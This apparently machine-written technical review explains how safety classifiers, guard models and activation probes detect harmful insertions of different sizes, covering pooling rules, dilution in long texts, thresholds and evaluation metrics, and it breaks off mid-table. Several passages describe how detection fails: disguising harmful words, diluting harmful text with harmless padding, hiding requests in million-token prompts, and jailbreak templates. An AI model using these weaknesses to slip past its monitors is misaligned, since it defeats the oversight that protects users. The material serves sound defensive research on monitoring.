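# How the Size of Inserted Harmful Text Affects Detection by Safety Classifiers

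## Harmful insertions and how their detection is measured

Safety classifiers are programs that label text as harmful or harmless, or score how harmful it is. News sites and forums run them on comments, and AI companies run them on chatbot requests and replies. Often only a small part of a text is harmful, such as an insult in an otherwise polite letter or a page of dangerous instructions in a long document. Whether a classifier flags the text depends on what the harmful part says, how large it is, and how much harmless text surrounds it.

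Someone could insert harmful text of different sizes into a gardening club's notice about its spring planting day. They could add a word, changing "Dear members" to "Dear idiotic members", or a phrase, such as "you useless lot". They could also add a sentence, such as "Anyone who plants tulips is an idiot and should stay at home", or a longer passage, such as an 80-word paragraph that mocks the tulip growers one by one. The notice is the host text, and the size of the unit added to it is the insertion size, which some researchers call granularity. Researchers have mostly studied these sizes in separate experiments, with different detectors and different ways of counting success, so comparing their results requires some care with terms.

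### Insertion size and harmful share

The harmful share is the fraction of a text's words that belong to the harmful material. An insertion of a given size makes up a smaller share of a longer text. The table gives the share for each addition to the notice in a finished text of 250 words and in one of 32,000 words, about a third of a novel.

| Insertion | Words | Share of 250 words | Share of 32,000 words |
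|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1 | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| Phrase | 3 | 1.2% | 0.009% |
| Sentence | 12 | 4.8% | 0.04% |
| Passage | 80 | 32% | 0.25% |

The passage in the long document is eighty times as long as the single word in the short notice, but it makes up a smaller share of its text. In a text of fixed length, a larger insertion always makes up a larger share, so an experimenter who wants to separate the effects of size and share has to lengthen the host text along with the insertion.

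Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) define the share this way in *LongGuard*. They surrounded short labelled samples with neutral Wikipedia text to make documents of up to 32,768 words, and found that detection fell as the share fell, an effect called dilution.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied the harmful share of a prompt from 5% to 50% by mixing harmful and harmless sentences from social media. They measured length in tokens, which are the short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks that language models process as units. Their sentences averaged about 30 tokens, so a 25% share of a 600-token prompt means about five harmful sentences. Each insertion is still one sentence, but repetition gives the detector about five chances to find one.

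### Four kinds of detector

A toxicity classifier scores a short text for insults, hate or similar abuse. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that someone would probably leave the discussion. The service also gives separate scores for threats, profanity and other attributes. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* receives a toxicity score of 0.9 out of 1.0.

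Nobody has calibrated that number to any real-world quantity, so it is neither a probability nor a measure of severity, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They also report that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, so an insult near the end of the gardening notice would not affect the score, whatever its size. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service closes on 31 December 2026. Its scores will stay in the research record, however, as Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study it.

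Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Many also name a category of harm, according to the model descriptions in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark. Their outputs differ in form, so *RePolicy* (2026), which compares nine guard models on records of AI agents' actions, converts them all to "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard 4 writes one of these labels on its first line. ShieldGemma gives a probability that the text breaks a stated policy, and *RePolicy* counts 0.5 or more as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which *RePolicy* also counts as unsafe.

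When a record exceeded the length limit set for a particular guard model, *RePolicy* kept the beginning and end and cut out the middle. The model could not detect an insertion that fell in the removed part.

A safety judge is any model that decides whether a text is harmful, usually to grade an experiment. It can be a guard model or a general language model with a grading prompt. *RePolicy* gives ten general models the same instruction and accepts only replies that contain the exact label "safe" or "unsafe". Other judges return a score between 0 and 1. Judges often receive the request together with the response, since whether a paragraph is harmful can depend on the question it answers.

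The remaining kind, the activation probe, does not process the text itself. As a language model works through a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the decision as

flag the text if σ(f(X) + b) > τ,

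where X holds one list of activations per token, f is the trained probe, b is a constant, σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. Somewhere inside f, a rule called pooling has to turn many token scores into one. Because the language model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little cost. The main probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes in 5,120 numbers per token from a single layer and has about 350,000 trainable parameters. The guard models in the *RePolicy* comparison have between 4 and 12 billion.

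The guard model and probe categories overlap. The guard model in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is also a probe, because it consists of a detector on top of another model's activations.

### Thresholds and counts

Most of these detectors first produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which text is flagged. The comment tool described in the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* page uses a default threshold of 0.8 on the Perspective score. A commenter who exceeds it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scores above 0.8, it goes to a human moderator. Otherwise, it appears as normal. Suppose the gardening notice scored 0.1 as written, 0.6 with one rude word and 0.85 with the rude sentence. The tool would flag only the version with the sentence at a threshold of 0.8, but both altered versions at 0.5. A finding that single words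 "evade" the detector may therefore be mostly a result of the threshold.

A classifier with a lower threshold flags more harmful texts but also more harmless ones. The following definitions of the usual measures use invented counts for 100 notices with harmful insertions and 100 without.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 10 | 90 | 100 |

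Unsafe recall is the percentage of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 70 out of 100, or 70%. Some papers call it the detection rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the percentage of harmless texts that it flags, here 10%. Precision is the percentage of flags that are correct, 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.78.

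Macro-F1 is the average of two such numbers, one for the harmful class and one for the harmless class.

Unsafe recall must be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 88% of harmful texts of about 250 words when its "controversial" label counted as unsafe, and 57% when it counted as safe. Counting the label as unsafe also raised the false alarm rate from about 4% to about 15%. The 31-point difference in recall has nothing to do with insertion size, yet it is as large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to insertion size. Some test sets cannot measure false alarms because they contain no harmless records. One of the six in the *RePolicy* comparison, for example, consists of 2,653 harmful records.

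F1 has a different weakness. It depends on how common harmful texts are in the test. Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave Llama 3, a general language model, single sentences from a dataset in which about 11% were toxic, then from a version with equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences. Recall was 98% both times, but precision rose from 28% in the original dataset to 76% in the balanced one, and F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.86. The published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 30% in both, so the model behaved the same way in both tests. F1 scores from two studies of different insertion sizes are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use similar proportions of harmful and harmless texts.

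For this reason, developers who run classifiers on real traffic often choose a false alarm rate first and then measure how much harmful text the classifiers catch. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds at which their classifiers would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. With a threshold that strict, a classifier can rarely flag a text because of one harsh word.

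The unit of measurement also differs between studies. Chen and colleagues ask for one verdict on each document. Ghorbanpour and Fraser ask the model to list the numbers of the harmful sentences, and they compute recall over sentences. If a model finds one of the five harmful sentences in a document, its recall is 20%, while an "unsafe" verdict on the same document would count as a full success.

Attack success rate has two meanings, which apply to different systems. In work on classifiers, it is the percentage of deliberately altered texts that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 70 of 100 harmful notices. Someone then rewrites those 70, and 42 of them get through. The attack success rate is 42 out of 70, or 60%. Unsafe recall falls from 70% to 28%, because the classifier now catches only 28 of the 100 notices.

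In work on chatbots, attack success rate is the percentage of harmful goals for which a judge decides that the chatbot produced a harmful answer. It can be measured without a safety classifier. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that succeeded against the chatbot Mistral-7B in 99% of cases. When the researchers filtered both the prompts and the answers, an average of 4% of cases passed, across six filters. The 99% rate reflects the chatbot's training and is almost no guide to whether a classifier would have flagged the text.

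The judge's mistakes also affect the chatbot version. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 responses, most of them to attacks, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because another automatic judge had already marked every response in it as harmful. To correct for a judge's mistakes, the paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge reports 50% and is right about 60% of the responses it marks as harmful, the corrected rate is 30%.

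### Three operations that share a name

Papers use words like "insertion", "injection" and "attack" for at least three things that people do to a text.

One method is to add harmful text to a harmless host, which changes the correct label. The gardening notice was safe before the sentence about tulip growers was added, and a moderator could reasonably call it abusive afterwards. The experimenter tests whether the classifier's label changes too.

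Disguising a harmful term does not change the text's correct label. Someone whose insult a filter has caught might misspell "idiot", choose a milder-looking synonym or rephrase the whole sentence. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the original a clean sample and the altered version an adversarial sample. The two must mean the same thing, and the detector must have classified the original correctly. They sort such edits into character, word and sentence levels, which describe the size of the edit rather than the size of a harmful insertion. A one-character edit can disguise one word in a page-long tirade and leave the harmful share of the text practically the same.

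Adding harmless text to harmful content also leaves the correct label unchanged, but it reduces the harmful share of the text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) blended harmful passages with longer harmless ones, and the detection rate of each of four safeguards fell by at least 0.25.

Adding a 12-word insult about tulip growers to a 238-word planting notice can produce the same text as adding the notice to the insult, but detection is measured against a different baseline. Starting from the clean notice, researchers measure how often the insult raises a new flag. If they start from the insult alone, which the classifier already flags, they measure how often adding the notice removes the flag. The same classifier could look good on one measure and poor on the other. For example, it might flag 60%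 of the combined texts, which is a rise from 5% for the notices alone but a fall from 95% for the insults alone.

Some experiments fit none of these descriptions. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one unrelated harm word to already harmful prompts and counted how often a chatbot refused. When the word came at the end, Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose by 30 percentage points. The chatbot should have refused these prompts even without the added word, and a refusal is not a harm label. The result is therefore good evidence that one word can change a model's behaviour, but only indirect evidence about whether a classifier would detect that word in otherwise harmless text.

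### The labelling problem

Every measure above assumes that the correct label is known, but for the smallest insertions it is often doubtful. "Idiotic" in the gardening notice might be an insult to the members or the organiser's joke about the committee. The makers of the forum software Discourse give the example of a friendly message, roughly "I love you, man" with a swear word in the middle. A classifier would be correct to let this message through. Perspective's severe toxicity model would do so, but its standard toxicity model would flag the message at the default setting.

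Sentences give an annotator more context than single words do. In the instructions for their models, Ghorbanpour and Fraser list "I hate this weather" as harmless and "You are stupid" as toxic. Both are hostile in tone, but only the second targets a person. Passages of dangerous instructions are even easier to label. Chu and colleagues had two people label 400 harmful passages from their collection, whose texts average about 311 tokens. The two agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and after discussion they labeled all 400 harmful. An automatic moderation tool had already selected the passages, so borderline cases were probably rare. Even so, a set of single words seems very unlikely to get the same result without any context.

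"Harmful" can mean several things, which makes detection harder to measure. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) distinguish whether the wording is offensive, whether the author means harm, and whether the text contains detail that someone could act on. They had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, then used fixed rules to turn the scores into labels. The wording counts as offensive only if the text scores above 2 for sensitive language, a cut-off chosen so that one mildly sensitive word would not be enough. To count as actionable, a text must score above 3 for a harmful theme and above 4 for either procedural steps or concrete detail. An insertion therefore almost always needs to be longer than one word to count as actionable, though a sentence of instructions can be enough.

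Zhang, Peng and Loftin then asked four language models to judge texts by one criterion at a time, either offensive wording, harmful intent or actionable detail. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted words as offensive, and to miss hostile intent and usable instructions. On a set of public comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91% of the texts labelled as having offensive wording but only 25% of those labelled as having harmful intent. The labels came from another model's scores, and their agreement with an existing human-labelled dataset was 86% for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for actionable detail. The exact figures therefore deserve less weight than the direction of the errors.

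Insertion experiments can mismeasure detection if they label every text with an insertion as harmful. Suppose an experimenter adds one rude word to each of 100 notices. Human readers find 40 of them abusive and the other 60 merely blunt, and a classifier flags 35 of the 40 and none of the 60. Its unsafe recall is 87.5% by the readers' labels, but 35% if every notice counts as harmful. The lower figure makes the classifier look bad at detecting single words, even though it mostly agreed with the readers. Labelling this way distorts recall much less when the insertion is a passage of dangerous instructions, because nearly every reader would call that harmful. Some of the apparent improvement in detection from words to passages could therefore come from the labels.

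Most people would not call a 32,000-word novel abusive because of one insult, but a company that screens documents for weapon instructions would want to know about a single paragraph. Chen and colleagues give each document the label of the sample inside it, so any harmful part makes the whole document unsafe. Ghorbanpour and Fraser do not have to decide when a harmful part makes the whole unsafe, because they keep a separate label for every sentence.

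## How a classifier turns many tokens into one verdict

Chen and colleagues label a document unsafe if any part of it is harmful. A classifier that matches this labeling rule would flag a document whenever one part looks harmful enough. Many classifiers instead compute something closer to an average over the text, so a small insertion has little effect on the verdict. The pooling rule therefore strongly affects which insertion sizes a classifier can detect.

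Pooling is easiest to study in activation probes, because researchers write the rule down as a formula and can swap it for another. In the simplest probe, token number j in a text of n tokens gets the score

s_j = w · x_j,

where x_j is the token's list of activations and w is a list of learned weights. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A token's score also depends on the words before it, because the language model uses them to compute the activations. "Shoot" could score high after "I am going to" and low after "a wedding photo".

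The illustration below uses invented numbers and ignores this effect of context. Every harmful token scores 8 and every other token scores −2. Each word counts as one token, and the probe flags any text whose pooled score is above 0. The insertions are the same sizes as in the gardening notice: a word (1 token), a phrase (3), a sentence (12) and a passage (80).

### Rules that average the scores

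Mean pooling gives every token the same weight:

f = (1/n) Σ s_j.

In the illustration, a text with k harmful tokens out of n has a pooled score of −2 + 10k/n, which is above 0 only if more than 20% of the tokens are harmful. A 300-token text would need more than 60 harmful tokens, so the probe flags the passage and misses the other three insertions. Mean pooling suits harm that runs through most of a text, such as a page-long tirade.

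Last-token pooling uses only the final score:

f = s_n.

A probe that reads only the last token can still judge the whole text, because the language model has processed all of it by then and its activations there can carry a summary of what came before. The size of an insertion matters only through its effect on that summary. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that last-token probes on three language models caught between 96% and 100% of the harmful requests in two standard collections. The probes also did well on plain requests from a third collection, but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts meant to get a chatbot to drop its safeguards. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but would also have raised more false alarms on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

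Guard models depend on a similar summary. A guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" computes that word after the last token of the text, using what its attention layers have carried forward. Many toxicity classifiers build on BERT, an older language model that turns a text into a single list of numbers. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Some models take the mean over all tokens, while the original BERT uses attention to gather the text into one special marker token. The paper approximates this gathering as a weighted average of the text's sentences, which would make it subject to dilution too.

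Softmax and attention pooling are explicit weighted averages:

f = Σ a_j s_j, where a_j = exp(m_j) / Σ exp(m_i).

The weights a_j add up to 1, and a token with a higher m_j gets a larger weight. In softmax pooling, m_j is the token's own score divided by a constant φ, the temperature. The result is close to the mean score when the temperature is very high and close to the highest score when it is very low. In attention pooling, m_j comes from a second list of learned weights, so the probe learns separately how strongly a token indicates harm and how much that token should count.

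A token can have a high harm score but get less attention weight than other tokens. In one prompt from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the word "jammer" had a high harm score, but "research" and "purposes" got more of the attention weight, and the probe rated the prompt as low-stakes.

Suppose that attention gives a harmful token e⁴ times the weight of another token, or about 55 times. The pooled score is then

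f = −2 + 10 × 55k / (55k + n − k).

In a 300-token text, the 12-token sentence makes up 4% of the tokens but gets 69% of the weight, and the pooled score is near 5. In a 32,000-token text, the same sentence gets 2% of the weight, and the score falls to about −1.8. A single harmful token in a 300-token text gets 15% of the weight, and the score is about −0.5, so the probe narrowly misses it.

Using attention instead of the mean lowers the harmful share needed for a flag from 20% to about 0.46%. The probe can detect the sentence in texts of up to about 2,600 tokens and the passage in texts of up to about 17,500. It will still miss an insertion of any fixed size if the host text is long enough. To separate this dilution from other effects of length, Chen and colleagues use control documents made only of copies of a harmful sample, so the harmful share is 100% at any length.

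*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If the values m_j stay within fixed limits, the weight on each token must shrink towards zero as the text grows. The proof also covers the attention layers inside language models with a fixed vocabulary, so the attention weights in a guard model with no explicit pooling rule must also shrink when the text is long enough.

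The remedy may be easier to achieve than this suggests. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses texts with two kinds of token, as in the illustration, and shows that the necessary gap in m_j grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The gap in the illustration is 4. For a text containing the 12-token sentence to reach a pooled score of 0, the gap would have to be about 6.5 at 32,000 tokens and about 10 at 900,000. The paper also analyses α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give unimportant tokens a weight of exactly zero. With α-entmax, if the gap is large enough, the important tokens share all the weight, however long the text is.

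### Rules that take a maximum

Maximum pooling uses the highest score anywhere in the text:

f = max_j s_j.

In the illustration, taking the maximum gives 8 for all four insertions and any length of text. This makes it the natural rule for single words, provided the word is harmful enough to score highly by itself.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares pooling rules on sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Maximum pooling worked best for the social and governance sentences, while last-token pooling worked best for the environmental ones, which were easier to classify. According to the paper, maximum pooling strengthens signals found in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers than mean pooling.

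Whether the maximum or the mean works better also depends on whether each token is processed before pooling. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested the two rules on a different task, detecting false statements by language models. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when the researchers pooled the raw activations, but better in all twelve when a small neural network processed each token first. The maximum probably did worse on raw activations because taking the maximum of each activation separately mixes numbers from different tokens, which loses the patterns within any one token.

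A compromise between the mean and the maximum is to average the scores within a short window, slide the window along the text, and keep the highest average. For a window of T tokens, the maximum of rolling means is

f = max_i (1/T) Σ s_(i+t), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The score still depends on the harmful share, but of a window instead of the whole text. With a 10-token window, the scores in the illustration are −1 for the word, 1 for the phrase, and 8 for the sentence and the passage. With the 40-token window McKenzie and colleagues use, the phrase drops to about −1.3 and the sentence to 1. The length of the window therefore sets the smallest insertion the probe can detect, and the length of the host text has no effect.

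Kramár and colleagues combine this rule with attention. Their probe takes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and keeps the highest average. This makes the probe much more sensitive to single words. In the illustration, one harmful token gets 86% of the weight in its window, and the pooled score rises from −1 to 6.6.

Their other new rule, MultiMax, takes several maximums and adds them up:

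f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

Here y_j is token j's activations after a small neural network has processed them. Each v_h is a separate list of learned weights, called a head. One head might respond to the name of a hacking technique and another to a request for instructions. Because each head picks its own token, the scores for these two cues add up even if the cues are thousands of tokens apart. Like the plain maximum, MultiMax can pick out single tokens, but it can also combine a few scattered ones.

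The table gives the pooled scores from the illustration. Scores above 0 lead to a flag.

| Pooling rule | Length of text | Word (1) | Phrase (3) | Sentence (12) | Passage (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 300 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.6 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 32,000 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 300 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Attention | 32,000 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Maximum of rolling means, 10-token window | Either | −1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
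| Maximum | Either | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

### The cost of a maximum

The table makes the maximum look like the best rule, but it covers only harmful texts. Suppose that each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false trigger, meaning that it scores as high as a harmful one. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one false trigger in a harmless text is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

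If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, the false alarm rate is about 3% for a text of 300 tokens and about 96% for one of 32,000. To keep the rate at 1% for the longer text, the chance per token would have to fall to about 1 in 3 million.

Windows greatly reduce false alarms from isolated errors. With 10-token windows and equal weights, the pooled score rises above 0 only if three false triggers fall in the same window. If errors were independent, the probability of this in a 32,000-token text would be about one in a million. The true rate would be much higher because real errors cluster. For example, a lecture on viruses contains many alarming words close together. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens when they train their probe, so that a spuriously high score on one token cannot cause a whole conversation to be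 flagged. This averaging also weakens detection of single harmful words.

Which of these errors matters more depends on the texts. Three studies of activation probes reached different conclusions about the best pooling rule, apparently mostly because the evidence appeared in different places in their test texts.

### Evidence spread through a conversation

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules: mean, last token, softmax, attention, maximum, and maximum of rolling means. The task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. This category is broader than harmful text. A patient's question about chest pain, for example, is high-stakes but not harmful.

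The researchers trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 messages that GPT-4o wrote. Most messages were about 20 to 200 words long. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, posts about mental health and attempts to misuse chatbots. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous cases.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with similar results. Using the last token did poorly throughout. The two maximum rules did nearly as well as the best methods only on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may determine the label. The researchers suggest that in the other datasets, the right label often depends on the whole conversation, which is reflected in an average but mostly lost in a maximum.

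The attention probe had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on the test sets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Performance was still weak at strict thresholds. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model in the comparison found 55%.

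The researchers also wrote some difficult prompts by hand. One asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. The attention probe rated it as high-stakes, then as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". In another test, they put a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for help harassing people, which lowered the score.

Attention pooling can produce both errors. The delivery question is 18 words long, and in the illustration, one high-scoring token among 18 would give a pooled score of 5.6. The itinerary adds harmless tokens that take weight away from the rest. Each example is a single prompt, so we can't tell from them how common these errors are.

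The labels apply to whole conversations of at most about 4,000 tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about small insertions in long texts.

### Short requests in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested that case. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. The attacks in the training data were all under 10,000 tokens. For the test, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of computer code, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a 90-token harmful request makes up 0.01% of the text.

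They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They set the thresholds on the same data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the long prompts in the test were longer than any used to select the probes or set their thresholds.

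| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes failed mainly on the long prompts. They missed only 13.7% and 10.0% of short attacks. The short and long tests used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

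Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks and flagged none of the 812 harmless long prompts. When they chose the thresholds with a different weighting of errors, it missed 92.2% and again flagged none. These results contradict their statement, when introducing MultiMax, that attention pooling "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms.

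The failure they measured is therefore missed harm, as the dilution formula predicts. They credit MultiMax with preventing dilution, and *Speculative Probing* (2026), which uses MultiMax as a baseline, describes MultiMax's purpose the same way. False alarms became a problem when they trained a probe with attention pooling and switched it to MultiMax for the test. That probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

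The other maximum rules have the same drawback. The running average in the table gives half its weight to the newest token, so in the illustration one false trigger after a run of harmless tokens would lift it from −2 to 3, which is enough for a flag. The running average therefore gives little more protection against false triggers than a plain maximum, and it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Extra heads probably made MultiMax worse for a related reason. Each head adds its own highest score to the total, and the highest of a million scores tends to be larger than the highest of a thousand, even in harmless text.

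The maximum of rolling means with attention kept both errors low, and the researchers selected it for their further experiments. Small differences between the best probes mean little, because one percentage point is at most about four of the 436 long attacks left after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data.

The last row of the table shows that attention pooling can work on very long prompts. Training on long prompts cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, though it took 22 times the resources to train. This fits the logarithmic result above, since a probe needs only a moderately larger gap between harmful and harmless tokens to handle much longer text. Short training prompts create little need for the probe to learn that larger gap.

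On twelve public datasets without the change in length, attention had a median AUROC of 0.975, slightly above the 0.969 of the MultiMax versions. In this study, maximum rules did better only on texts much longer than those in training.

A summary score can hide a probe's failure on long attacks. The attention probe missed nearly nine in ten of them, while the selected probe missed about one in thirty. Yet their weighted errors over all the tests were close, at 3.5% and 2.6%, because the weighting gives so much importance to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

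### Harmless texts with alarming words

A harmless text can also contain many words that look dangerous, so false triggers are not always isolated. Biologists discussing their work use many of the same terms as someone who wants to build a biological weapon. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that softmax and maximum rules make this problem worse, because they let a few high-scoring terms decide the verdict.

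The training labels are part of why the probe relies on the names of dangerous agents. Each label covers a whole conversation, so the probe has to learn which tokens made the conversation harmful, and those names are an easy pattern to learn. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reduces this ambiguity by labelling smaller chunks of text.

He and colleagues kept the conversation labels and changed the pooling rule used in training. Their method first averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues do, which gives one window score z_t at each position t. It then takes the mean of the K highest window scores:

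f = (1/K) Σ z_t, over the K highest windows.

With their default of K = 8, a conversation counts as harmful only if its eight highest-scoring windows have a high average score. The training also penalises uneven window scores in harmless conversations, to discourage spikes around single terms. The researchers exempted harmful conversations because real evidence can be uneven, for instance when a request comes early and the details much later. In use, the probe replaces the top-K step with a running average, in which each new window score has a weight of 10%.

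A single sentence can meet the requirement for eight windows, because each window starts one token after the previous one and eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens. A single token with an extreme score appears in 16 windows, so the requirement cannot exclude it. Only the averaging within each window and the penalty can protect against such a token. The rule favours harmful material of about a sentence or more. When the researchers tried other values of K, 8 did better than both 4 and 16, and they suggest that 16 brings in windows with little relevant evidence.

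They measured performance with log-space AUROC, which covers only false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe of Cunningham and colleagues scored 65.4%. Top-K pooling raised the score to 78.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 82.2%. On the chemistry tests, the corresponding scores were 78.9%, 81.0% and 81.7%.

He and colleagues also report that unsafe recall at a 1% false alarm rate improved by 35.55%. They probably mean percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%.

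Scores on the two biology test sets depended heavily on the harmless texts. In the first set, these were ordinary chatbot conversations, and the researchers' version of Kramár and colleagues' rolling-means probe scored 93.4%, close to the new method's 96.0%. In the second, the harmless texts were also about biology, and the probe scored 19.6% and the new method 68.3%. A probe that reacts to a few biological terms can do well on the first set, where those terms are rare in harmless texts, and badly on the second. This comparison doesn't retest the Gemini results, because the language model, training data and type of harm were all different.

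He and colleagues then tested more directly how alarming words affect the probes. They combined 64 terms related to biological weapons with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and translation questions. One language model wrote the prompts, and another removed any that looked even slightly suspicious. On the remaining 448 prompts, AUROC fell for every probe. The new method beat the probe of Cunningham and colleagues by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 points on Qwen3-8B. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse on these prompts, so the problem is not limited to probes with simple pooling rules.

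On the high-stakes datasets of McKenzie et al., the new method lost its advantage, scoring up to 1.4 points below the best other probe. On Llama, it scored 66.5%, compared with 74.0% for the fine-tuned classifier. The conversations in these datasets average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the biology and chemistry tests. He et al. attribute the result to the shorter texts and the looser definition of the category. It also fits McKenzie et al.'s finding that simple averages work well when the evidence is spread through a conversation.

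Some errors occur under any pooling rule. Most of the probes in He and colleagues' comparison flagged conversations about *Plague Inc.*, a computer game in which the player spreads a disease around the world. A discussion of the game's strategy can contain alarming language throughout. If the token scores do not reflect that the subject is a game, an average, a maximum and a count of windows will all give the wrong verdict.

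## Single harmful words inserted into a text

When a text contains a single inserted harmful word, the classifier's decision depends heavily on that word's score, because no other harmful word can make up for a low one. An openly abusive or dangerous word can be enough to get the text flagged, sometimes wrongly. A word with a hidden meaning may score no higher than the harmless words around it.

### Adding or replacing one word

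The most detailed measurements come from the study of chatbot refusals by Zhang and colleagues. They drew up a list of 99 harm words, such as "bomb" and "hack", from the categories of two public safety benchmarks. They inserted one of these words at the start, middle or end of 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B did not always refuse. The model answered each version ten times, and another language model checked whether each answer contained an explicit refusal. Inserting a word raised the refusal rate by 32 percentage points at the start of the prompt, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end.

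To check whether the model refused because it took the stray word for part of the request, the researchers asked the same model, in a separate chat, to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. On the prompts where it named the right word with a probability above 90%, refusal still rose by 31, 19 and 33 points, so the word affected the model's answers even when the model could identify it.

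The researchers repeated the test on eight models, using 130 prompts that every model had answered at least some of the time. The table gives the refusal rate for the original prompts and the rise in percentage points at each position.

| Model | Original refusal rate | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | +2 | 0 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | +21 | +12 | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +37 |
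| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | +34 | +21 | +46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | +10 | +8 | +29 |
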